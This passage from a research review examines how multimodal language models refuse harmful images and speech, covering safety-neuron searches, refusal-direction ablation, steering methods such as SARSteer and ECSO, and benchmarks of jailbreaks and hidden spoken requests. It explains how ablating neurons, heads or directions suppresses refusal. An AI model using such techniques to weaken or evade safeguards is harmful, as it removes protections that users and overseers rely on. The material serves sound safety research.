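Some older models conflict with the account in the opposite direction. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight topics from MM-SafetyBench. The model gave harmless replies to 81.9% of typed requests, 85.0% of pictures and 48.1% of images that contained only the harmful words. (The paper prints the last average as 31.7%, but its figures for the eight topics average 48.1%, which also matches the improvement it reports.) The high rate for pictures may not reflect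 refusal, because the model may have missed the harm. For example, it answered one picture with harmless steps for a computer project. The rate for images of words is harder to reconcile with the account. A model that gives a harmful answer to such an image has usually read the words, so readable harmful words are often not enough to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse.

### Searching for safety neurons

Li and colleagues also searched inside the ten models for the neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is a single number that an attention or MLP component computes, read at the last position of the prompt. Each model has about a million candidates. The search has three steps:

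1. They train probes to separate harmful prompts that the model refused from harmless prompts that it answered. They keep the neurons that differ unusually strongly between the two groups, about 1,800 to 2,300 per model.
2. They test up to 500 of these one at a time. On each of 250 harmful prompts, they replace the neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts and measure how far the probability of a refusal opener falls. The average drop has to stand out from the drops for 300 control neurons.
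3. When one neuron goes silent, backups can take over its job. They therefore hold the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and search again, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

They ran this search once with typed requests and once with harmful and harmless photographs, each paired with the neutral instruction from their refusal tests. They found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total, but only 0 to 9 visual ones. The pattern also holds in natively multimodal models. Qwen3.5-9B had 100 text neurons and 9 visual ones, and Gemma 4 31B had 123 text neurons and no visual ones.

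Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on new requests from the same benchmarks and by 2 to 21 points on a different benchmark. Ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on new photographs from the same collection, but changed it by at most 6.3 points on other images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating a single visual neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on the new photographs and had no effect on the other images. That neuron probably responds to something particular to the collection, 82.5% of which came from one dataset.

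### Counting directions

Single neurons may be the wrong unit, because a model can spread one feature over many of them. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for directions, using generalised eigenvalue decomposition (GEVD). This method finds the direction v that maximises a ratio

(vᵀAv) / (vᵀBv)

where the matrices A and B describe two kinds of variation in the hidden states. Here, the method ranks directions by how well they separate harmful from safe inputs. Li and colleagues removed the top k directions at one layer and measured refusal as k increased. If a few directions carry the signal, refusal should fall early and then level off.

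The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, with refusals scored by keyword. The random columns show the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The last column shows the effect of removing the top directions minus the effect of removing random ones, both measured on images.

| Directions removed | Text, top | Text, random | Images, top | Images, random | Images, difference |
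|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Li and colleagues conclude that about 5 directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. The text result levels off at five directions, but refusal drops by only 5 points, so nearly all of it remains. Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusals by ablating one direction at every layer. The text result may therefore level off because Li and colleagues ablated at only one layer, and later layers can compensate.

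The image result is also less diffuse than it looks. The first direction alone lowered refusal by 30 points, and the difference from random directions grew only from 25 points with one direction to 28 with fifty. In three Qwen3-VL models, the drop for images grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, but Li and colleagues give the comparison with random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL. All four models are adapted, so the only evidence for a diffuse visual signal in natively multimodal models is the neuron counts.

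### What else could produce the asymmetry

Variation among the photographs could explain part of the difference in neuron counts. The harmful images cover 21 categories, so a neuron that responds to knives may be important for refusing a few images but look unimportant when the search averages its effect over 250 prompts. Typed prompts also vary in topic, but most are worded as requests for help.

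The search could also find little because a model rarely refuses. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful photographs in the search, so we can learn almost nothing from its count of zero. Weak refusal doesn't seem to explain the result for Gemma 4 31B, which refused more than 90% of them under keyword scoring. But keyword scoring covers the whole reply, while the replacement test considers only the first token. If Gemma described the photograph before declining, its first-token score would already be near zero, and replacing a neuron could hardly lower it.

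Refusal also seems more fragile for images than for text. Removing 50 random directions lowered it by 25 points for images and 3 points for text. If control neurons are similarly disruptive for images, a real safety neuron has to cause a larger drop in refusal to stand out from them.

The single instruction is a less likely cause of the low counts, because keeping the text constant should make the effect of the photograph easier to detect. However, the search would miss neurons that matter only for other instructions. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate visual safety from visual information in general. Telling indoor from outdoor photographs might take just as many directions.

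### One mechanism or two

Even if the visual signal is diffuse, its many features could feed into the refusal mechanism that already handles text. Li and colleagues tested this by ablating each set of neurons and showing the models harmful pictures with the neutral instruction. The last two columns give the change in refusal, in points.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Refusal before (%) | Text neurons ablated | Visual neurons ablated |
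|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 88.7 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 57.8 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 50.8 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
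| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4 | +0.2 | – |

In nine of the ten models, ablating neurons identified using only text made the model refuse fewer harmful pictures. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusal fell by 32.7 points on pictures but by only 8.0 points on explicitly harmful text. Refusal of pictures therefore depends partly on the neurons that produce refusal of text, which supports the explanation that many inputs feed into one refusal mechanism.

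It is then puzzling that the visual search didn't find these neurons. The search tests each neuron alone, so it may have missed them because each contributes too little to the refusal of pictures, even though the whole set matters.

Two other studies tested groups of neurons or larger components and found more concentrated effects. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, listed the MLP neurons that contribute most to the output on harmful inputs, excluding those that are also prominent on harmless ones. They kept neurons that appeared on the lists for both image and text risks, in English and at least one other language. Switching these off in Qwen3-VL-8B raised attack success from 30.7% to 50.4% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 51.0% when it was mainly in the text. Switching off random neurons in the same layers changed either rate by less than 3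 points.

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) examined attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each output many numbers. On MM-SafetyBench inputs that the models had refused, ablating five heads raised attack success by 59 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 points in MiniGPT-v2. *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found a small set of heads whose ablation weakens refusal. Some of these inputs may contain written words, so the heads could be responding to text. Even so, whether refusal of images looks diffuse evidently depends on the kind of unit researchers ablate.

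A shared mechanism would also explain why refusal directions computed from text can work on images, as D'Incà and colleagues found with MARS. Recognising harm in photographs may involve many directions, while the decision to refuse depends on a few.

Suppose a model captions every image internally and uses only the caption to decide whether to refuse, much as a speech model could work from an internal transcript. It would still need many different neurons, each relevant to a few photographs, to recognise knives, syringes and broken locks. Ablating its text safety neurons would reduce refusal of pictures, and text refusal directions would work on pictures too. The model would therefore show much of what Li and colleagues found without having a visual safety mechanism.

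However, the visual search should have found dozens of text safety neurons in this model, since they would serve the same function for pictures as for typed requests. Real models probably don't work exactly like this, unless the measurement problems kept the search from finding those neurons.

The imaginary model also shows why we can't settle premise 6 by examining neurons. If the model refused when its caption read "a burglar breaks into a house" but answered when the caption read "a man opens a door with a crowbar while the owners are away", its refusal would depend on the wording. If it refused in both cases, its refusal would depend on the harm. The same neurons could be involved either way, so we need tests that change the words and keep the meaning.

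### Changing the words of a typed request

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming vocabulary, using 120 of each kind. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful prompts, whether or not they contained words from a list of alarming terms, so the test could not show whether those words make it more likely to refuse a harmful prompt. It also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 8% of ordinary ones. SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less, refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without, and 12% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

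Harm mattered much more than the listed words in both models. But a harmful prompt without those words still describes the harm in other words, and the models may respond to these too.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), from a different group than the blank-canvas tests, tested eight text models by changing individual words in their prompts. Adding an unrelated harmful word to the end of a prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points. The added word may have changed what the request seemed to mean, so the increase may not be a reaction to the word alone. In a related test on Qwen3.5-4B with harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request.

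Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test. For each harmless prompt that a model refused, Zhang and colleagues replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, compared with at most 2 points when they replaced an unimportant word. On harmful prompts, similar replacements lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points.

Refusal therefore depends partly on wording. However, the method worked for only 64% of the harmful prompts, and for about a quarter, there was no harm-free word with the same meaning. Language models, not people, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and a milder synonym may state the harm less clearly. Using a picture removes every harmful word at once, so it could have a larger effect than replacing a single word.

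Training can create this dependence on words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes models trained on 256 harmful queries. Only the replies to queries containing a chosen keyword, such as "kill", included an explicit refusal, and the rest gave reasons without one. The models then became less likely to answer harmless queries containing that keyword, but answered other queries about as often as before. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a similar effect for whole phrases. Models refused harmless phrases taken from harmful training queries, but they refused less often the less similar the rewording made them to those queries.

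### Changing the language

Translation replaces every word while keeping the meaning, so it is a broader test than swapping in a synonym. If refusal depended only on particular English words, it should fail in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether ablating a refusal direction derived from English also suppresses refusal in other languages, and whether directions derived from three other languages transfer in the same way. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, describes the transfer as near-perfect between languages in which the model is well aligned for safety.

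Ivanova then added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages with good or partial alignment transferred broadly to other languages, but those from languages with very poor alignment did not reliably change refusal in any language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal is independent of language only in models that represent safety and language largely separately.

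Models also often refuse a request in English but answer it in a less common language, according to *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026). *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) finds that safety learned from widely used languages doesn't reliably transfer to other languages without training examples in those languages.

As with images, one refusal mechanism can serve many kinds of input, but some inputs don't activate it well. The transfer between languages is evidence against the idea that refusal depends on English words. It is weaker evidence that refusal follows meaning, because safety training may have taught the model separate trigger words in several languages, all leading to the same refusal direction. Failures in less common languages are also ambiguous, since the model may understand those languages less well.

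### Turning images into captions

Captioning puts the content of an image into words, so it can serve both as a defence and as a test of the accounts. In ECSO, Gou and colleagues' defence, a model that judges its own reply unsafe answers again without the image, using a caption that covers what the user's question needs. The table shows the percentage of harmless replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B on the eight topics described earlier.

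| Input | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Rendered text | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Pictures with text | 48.8 | 86.4 |

When an image contains rendered text, its caption mostly repeats that text, so the harm and the wording stay the same, but the words reach the backbone as ordinary text tokens. The encoding and displacement accounts give a reason to expect this change to improve refusal, but the wording account does not.

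However, ECSO also changes the prompt by telling the model, on the second attempt, to answer in a harmless and ethical way. Gou and colleagues credit this instruction for ECSO doing better than the original typed requests. Their results for VLSafe suggest that it may matter a great deal. The harm in VLSafe is in the typed text, so a caption adds no harmful words, yet ECSO raised the share of harmless replies from about 20% to 91.8%. When the second attempt included both the image and the caption, the share was still 85.6%, so about 65 of the 71 percentage points gained didn't require removing the image.

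Gou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removing the image is the key step. Their evidence is stronger on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the image and keeping the image did more damage.

Xu and colleagues' earlier comparison did not include the extra safety instruction, and the models they tested refused captions far more often than images. But those captions also put the harm into explicit words, so either the wording account or the encoding account could explain the difference. Comparing a blunt caption with a neutrally worded one that describes the same act would show how much the explicit wording contributes to refusal.

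ECSO helped less in newer models. When Shi and colleagues tested it on inputs whose harm was mainly in the image, it lowered attack success from 29.8% to 18.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 27.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly changed it in Llama 3.2 11B (24.0% to 23.9%). This is probably because Llama rarely judged its own replies harmful, and so almost never wrote a caption or tried again.

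## Speech and other sounds

A recording of someone saying "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house" contains the same words as the typed request, so it resembles an image of written text more than a picture of a scene.

A recording also contains information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's age, their tone of voice and the sounds around them. If a child asks how to use a power drill, the words are harmless, and only the voice gives the model a reason to send the child to an adult. Audio therefore lets us compare requests that are harmful as text with requests that are harmful only because of the voice or background sounds.

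### How often models refuse spoken requests

According to Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, early studies from 2024 and 2025 found that audio-language models complied with harmful speech far more often than with harmful text. Foo and Lee excluded the model LLaMA-Omni from their experiments because it refused almost nothing.

Refusal can look weaker or stronger depending on which requests are tested. Lin and colleagues converted text benchmarks to speech and added a typed instruction telling the model to give detailed steps for the question in the audio. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 51.6% of the FigStep requests, 27.5% of those from SORRY-Bench and 2.9% of those from AdvBench. Kimi-Audio's rates were 15.6%, 12.5% and 0%. To tell whether the models are less safe with speech than with text, we would also need their rates for the same requests as text.

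OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares refusal on text and speech in a natively multimodal model. OpenAI converted its text safety tests to speech with a voice synthesiser and scored transcripts of the spoken replies. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio, and it avoided over-refusal 81% of the time with text and 82% with audio.

OpenAI concludes that the safety training for text output carried over to audio output. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on audio, for example to refuse to identify people by their voices, so its refusals of spoken requests may not come only from text training. The finished product also runs a moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's speech and can block the reply, so this text filter could cause some of the refusals users see. The synthetic recordings may also have been easier for the model than real ones. The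 GPT-4o card mentions anecdotal evidence that safety weakened with background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions.

In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. They used 1,400 harmful prompts in 14 categories, all read by one synthetic voice, and counted only prompts that the model had understood. Qwen2-Audio refused about 46% and gave unsafe answers to 11%, while Phi-4 refused 50% and gave unsafe answers to 10%. Most of the other replies were harmless but were not refusals. On controversial topics, for example, Phi-4 refused only 10% of the prompts but gave unsafe answers to 1%.

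On their measure of inconsistency between text and audio, Qwen2-Audio scored about 31% and Phi-4 about 22%. The measure is a relative decline in safety, so it doesn't give the difference in percentage points. A 31% decline would be about 28 points from a safety rate of 90%, but about 16 points from a rate of 50%.

Newer models refuse harmful requests about as often in clean speech as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model versions in English and Chinese, presenting each harmful request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. The table gives the percentage of English requests that five of the models refused or safely redirected.

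| Model | Plain, text | Plain, clean speech | Plain, varied speech | Single-turn jailbreak, text | Single-turn jailbreak, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 22.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 24.3 | 29.4 |

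Refusal rates close to 100% could hide a small shift away from refusal. The jailbreaks lower the rates far enough to reveal one, but only Kimi-Audio refused spoken jailbreaks clearly less often than typed ones, and this difference disappeared in Chinese. Gemini 3 Flash refused spoken jailbreaks much more often than typed ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it recognised more harm in speech, because the scoring counted a harmless deflection as a refusal. A model that failed to follow a complicated spoken jailbreak would also have scored well.

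Speech did weaken refusal in one kind of task. Wang and colleagues gave the models private data, such as account numbers and API keys, in requests to repeat, format, check or save it. In English, Gemini 3 Pro revealed the data in response to 19.4% of typed requests and 81.1% of requests in clean speech. This looks like a failure of premise 5, since the model detected such data about as accurately in speech (76.9%) as in text (73.9%) but withheld it much less often.

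This is less clearly a safety failure. A user who reads out their own account number and asks the model to repeat it may not be doing anything harmful, and repeating numbers aloud is a normal way to confirm them. The effect also appears only in some models. Gemini 3 Flash also leaked more from speech than from text, but all five open models leaked slightly less from clean speech.

Results for voice products can reflect more than one model. OpenAI used the same infrastructure to train its flagship models and GPT-Live-1, the voice model described in its July 2026 system card, to respond safely. GPT-Live-1 can delegate complex work to the flagship models, and OpenAI's evaluations include this delegation. OpenAI also checks inputs and outputs. We therefore can't tell from a safe reply by the whole system whether the voice model itself would have refused.

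### Risks that a transcript leaves out

Wang and colleagues also tested requests that are harmless as text but call for caution because of something in the recording. A text model and a human reviewer first checked that each transcript was harmless by itself. Before every request, the tested models received a reminder that the speaker, delivery and background could matter.

A reply counted as appropriate only if it mentioned the relevant cue and then either warned the user or declined. To find out why models failed, Wang and colleagues also asked them directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. In another version, they stated the cue in writing. The table shows the results in percent for Gemini 3 Pro and the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni.

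| Cue | Gemini: identifies cue | Gemini: appropriate, audio | Gemini: appropriate, written cue | Qwen: identifies cue | Qwen: appropriate, audio | Qwen: appropriate, written cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Angry voice | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Child in background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |

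Both models usually identified a child's voice when asked but often failed to account for it when answering the request. The ordinary version of Qwen3-Omni showed the largest difference, identifying 90.0% of the children's voices but responding appropriately to only 0.5%. Anger is a different problem, because both models mostly failed to respond to it even when the text stated that the speaker was angry.

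Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models detect most cues and have learned how to respond to them, but fail to act on them. One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that a written note that the speaker is a child replaces the sound but also suggests that the speaker's age matters. Comparing it with a note about an irrelevant feature of the voice would help separate the two effects.

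Second, the accuracy of the direct answers may overstate how well the models detect age from a voice. Kimi-Audio scored only 1.3% on children's voices, although a model that always answered "adult" would score about 50% on an even mix of children and adults. The clips therefore seem to contain mostly children, so a model that tended to answer "child" would also score high. In a separate test with three age groups, however, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.0% of the time and the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni 65.0%, so both can detect age to some extent.

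The scoring is also strict, because a cautious reply that doesn't mention the child gets no credit. But this can't explain most of the failures, because Gemini 3 Pro answered 59.5% of the requests in a child's voice as if an adult had asked.

Even if the models detect that the speaker is a child, they must also combine the speaker's age with the request to recognise the risk, just as they must combine a harmful picture with a neutral instruction. These results therefore don't clearly show that premise 5 has failed.

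Earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that the early layers of audio-language models encode how someone speaks, but the middle layers focus on the content and gradually suppress this information. The cue could then be too weak when it reaches the layers that matter for refusal, so premise 2 would fail. A direct question might still recover the cue, because the question's tokens can draw on the audio in the early layers. This explanation fits the results, but Wang and colleagues did not examine hidden states.

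The voice could also affect refusal when the words are harmful. Aloufi and colleagues varied the speaker's accent and emotion while keeping the prompt the same, and found that the replies differed in how harmful they were. In Qwen2-Audio, the largest accent difference was between Indian speakers and American or Australian ones. OpenAI found no such variation across the voices it tried on GPT-4o. In VoxSafeBench, varying the speech hardly changed refusal of plain English requests.

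Models often don't recognise sounds without words. No model correctly identified sexual background sounds more than 55.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for human listeners. When seven of the models judged whether recordings were suitable, they correctly judged 90.8% of those with harmless background sounds but only 46.9% of those with unsafe ones. Premise 1 fails for many of these recordings, so failing to refuse them is not evidence of a safety gap.

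A second voice can also weaken refusal of spoken words. Wang and colleagues hid a harmful request, such as how to pick a lock, behind a harmless question about the weather. The models gave unsafe replies to 5 to 15% of these recordings. For each model, at least 46.8% of the unsafe replies were to hidden requests that the model handled safely when it heard them alone. Each model gave only 27 to 77 unsafe replies, but the results show that a model can refuse some spoken words in one recording and act on them in another.

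Most of the speech in these tests was synthetic. When three people recorded some of the scripts instead, the average safety and privacy scores changed by at most 3.2 points. This check covered angry voices and background cues but not children's voices or slurred speech.

### The refusal direction in speech models

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model refuses spoken requests with the same mechanism it uses for text. Foo and Lee investigated this question with 588 pairs of recordings in 14 categories of harm. Each pair had a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request to write malware and one about how security teams contain it.

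At each layer they tested, Foo and Lee computed the direction from the mean state for harmless recordings to the mean state for harmful ones, using the last token of the prompt. They then ablated this direction at one layer at a time, across all token positions, and measured the change in the refusal margin G, which compares the scores of refusal and compliance openers. The main test on Qwen2.5-Omni used 238 pairs from four categories not used to compute the direction.

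| Where they ablated | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Connector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Connector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The margin averaged 6.85 before ablation, and ablation at layer 16 brought it slightly below zero. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. The effect of ablation extended over many layers and was still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28. When Foo and Lee added the layer-16 direction to harmless recordings, the margin rose by 7.24.

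Setting the encoder's entire output to zero lowered G by 4.7 in a test with 16 recordings, so the tiny effect at the connector doesn't mean that the sound is unimportant. Foo and Lee had to average the vectors at the connector over the whole recording, because there was no equivalent of the last prompt token. This average could miss harm that depends on which words occur together and in what order. The connector may pass on the sounds of speech, while the backbone detects that the request is harmful. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out more complex safety signals at the connector.

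### Directions shared between text and speech

To test whether speech and text use the same direction, Foo and Lee also gave the prompts to the backbone as text and computed a second direction from the resulting states. Ablating this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of ablating the direction computed from speech. On typed prompts, the speech direction had 73% of the text direction's effect.

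The text and speech directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so each contains a substantial part that the other lacks. The nearly complete transfer from text to speech suggests that refusal of speech depends mostly on what the two directions share. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, which might mean that the speech direction also contains features of the recordings that have little to do with refusal of text.

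This transfer could come from shared wording, because every recording was an exact reading of a text prompt. To test this, Foo and Lee computed the speech direction from 541 pairs and ablated it on 47 other harmful recordings whose wording they had changed. Ablation had 0.75 times the effect it had on the original versions of the same requests. This supports premise 6, at least against the idea that refusal depends on exact phrases, but the reworded requests still stated the harm in words.

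Two checks led Foo and Lee to describe the direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness. As we saw, its effect at layer 16 fell to −1.79 when they replaced the templated harmless prompts with natural ones. In the other check, which used two different synthetic voices, G dropped by 2.86 and 2.93 for safe questions, compared with 6.75 and 7.58 for unsafe ones.

### When a lower margin doesn't change the answer

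Foo and Lee repeated the ablation in four other models. The table shows how often each model refused harmful recordings, its original margin, and the effect of ablation at one backbone layer. The last column gives the share of refusals that ablation turned into harmful answers.

| Model | Refused harmful speech (%) | G before | Change in G (layer) | Refusals turned into harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
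| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 (16) | 75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 (20) | 24 |
| Voxtral | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 (18) | 49 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 (20) | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 (20) | 0 |

In all five models, ablation in the backbone had a much larger effect than ablation at the audio interface. The result for Audio Flamingo 3 is less reliable because Foo and Lee computed and tested that model's direction on the same prompts.

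The written answers changed much less consistently than the margins. In DeSTA2.5, ablation lowered G by 6.03 but produced no harmful answers. Subtracting the changes from the original margins would leave DeSTA2.5 at about 2.2 and Ultravox at about 5.4, so both models would still lean towards refusal, while the other three margins would fall below zero. This may explain the difference, but we can't be sure because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs.

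Even a margin below zero directly affects only the first token. A model can begin with "Sure" and still decline later, or give a harmless answer. Ablation at a single layer is also weaker than ablation at every layer, which Arditi and colleagues used.

Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful recording in the behavioural test, so this study mainly explains how refusal works when it carries over to speech. It can't show what goes wrong when a model refuses a typed request but answers the same request in speech. Related models do fail this way. In the results from Guo and colleagues described earlier, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had an attack success rate of 56.6% on recordings from a different benchmark.

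### Why steering with speech can fail

Lin and colleagues seem to contradict Foo and Lee, because they conclude that directions computed from speech can't reliably make a model safer. They computed two vectors from spoken FigStep requests, each paired with a safe version that used similar words:

- The first is the mean state for safe requests minus the mean state for harmful requests.
- The second is the mean state for harmful requests that the model refused minus the mean state for harmful requests that it answered.

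They added each vector to the model's hidden states as it generated its answer. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with their own method, SARSteer, in the last row.

| Added vector | Qwen2-Audio, FigStep | Qwen2-Audio, SORRY-Bench | Kimi-Audio, FigStep | Kimi-Audio, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| Safe minus harmful | 84.0 | 75.5 | 72.4 | 55.0 |
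| Refused minus answered | 90.8 | 78.4 | 30.7 | 21.6 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 6.1 |

Lin and colleagues' first vector failed because it points from harmful to harmless states, the opposite of Foo and Lee's direction. Adding Foo and Lee's direction moves the model towards refusal, so adding this vector should move it away. In the toy model from earlier, the typed burglary request scored 8.0 along the refusal direction and the painting request 3.0. Adding the difference from harmful to harmless would lower the burglary request's score to 3.0, and the model would answer it. We would therefore expect attack success to rise, as it did, if the speech direction affects refusal.

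The second vector is harder to explain, because it points from answered to refused requests and should have made the models refuse more. The refused and answered requests may have differed in topic, which would add features unrelated to refusal to the vector. Adding the vector could also have disrupted the models and so weakened refusal. Adding random vectors of the same length would test for this disruption.

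Lin and colleagues propose a different reason. They plotted the hidden states of Qwen2-Audio with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Harmful and safe text overlapped in early layers and separated in later ones, whereas harmful and safe speech were separate at every layer they examined. They argue that speech has no shared region through which steering could move it from one group to the other.

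This plot is weak evidence for their explanation. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the distance between two groups in the plot can be misleading. Clear separation also doesn't prevent researchers from computing a difference between means. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful and harmless speech almost perfectly at every backbone layer they tested, and the speech direction still had a strong effect at layer 16.

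### A refusal direction from a typed sentence

SARSteer gets its direction from text but leaves the recording in the prompt. Lin and colleagues ran each harmful recording with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." and averaged the difference in hidden states:

v = mean[h(audio, instruction + refusal sentence)] − mean[h(audio, instruction)]

They then removed the part of v that lies along the ten main directions of variation in safe recordings. If the columns of U are these directions, the steering rule is

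h′ = h + α(v − UUᵀv)

with α = 0.1. The subtraction should reduce unnecessary refusals, because it keeps the vector from moving states along the directions in which safe requests vary most. Without it, attack success was similar, but the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones was worse.

SARSteer also widened the gap between Qwen2-Audio's refusal rates for harmful and safe requests, so the lower attack success isn't just a general increase in refusal. On the paired FigStep recordings, the model originally refused 62.0% of harmful requests and 21.6% of safe ones, a gap of about 40 points. With SARSteer, the gap was about 60 points. Since the method adds the same vector for every input, the hidden states must already have distinguished many of the harmful requests from the safe ones.

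This fits the displacement account, in which harmful speech lies too far from the refusal boundary to trigger refusal, but closer to it than safe speech. It also fits the recognition-without-refusal account, because the model may detect the harm without responding to it strongly enough. Either way, some of the information needed for refusal was present in requests that the model answered.

### Internal transcripts

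Refusal may work on plain speech because models turn recordings into an internal transcript. The backbone would then represent spoken words much as it represents typed ones, and the refusal learned from text would work as usual. DeSTA2.5 receives an explicit transcript. Foo and Lee suggest that other models may also reuse their text features, through an internal transcript.

This would explain why the text direction transferred to speech almost completely and why varied voices made little difference to refusal of plain requests. It would also explain why models often miss a child's voice, which a transcript doesn't include. Foo and Lee's reworded recordings don't test the idea, because a model could transcribe the new words just as well.

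If models work this way, premise 2 holds for the content of clear speech. The similar refusal rates for speech and text in VoxSafeBench also support premise 4 for plain requests, because a large shift away from refusal should have lowered the rates for speech. Guo and colleagues likewise found that audio states were closer to text states than image states were.

The evidence on premise 3 is limited. DeSTA2.5's backbone was frozen, which left its text-trained refusal intact, and the model refused 87% of harmful recordings. But this is an easy test because the model uses a transcript of the speech. We also don't have its refusal rate for the same requests as text, so we can't tell whether the 13% it didn't refuse reflects a gap between speech and text.

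These results may not extend to images. A clear recording of speech has essentially one correct transcript, and some speech encoders come from systems built to produce it. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, for example, both use versions of the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser. A picture of a burglary can be described in many ways, some of which mention a crime and others only a man at a door. The model has to identify what matters in the picture before it has anything comparable to the typed request.

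Turning an input into words does not always make a model refuse either. LLaVA-1.5 often fails to refuse even when the words in an image are readable, and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to about half of the spoken FigStep requests.

Sounds such as gunshots or screams are more like pictures than speech, because they have to be described rather than transcribed. Wu and colleagues compared sound clips with labels, and their results suggest that models can represent some sounds, such as a duck quacking, in a form related to text. But those sounds were harmless, and Foo and Lee tested only synthetic speech, so neither study shows whether a harmful sound without words would activate the refusal learned from text.

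## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Many corrections make multimodal models refuse harmful images more often, but their success is weak evidence about why the models failed to refuse in the first place. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes text models refuse even harmless requests. Any correction that adds some of this direction should therefore make a model refuse more often, whatever caused it to answer before.

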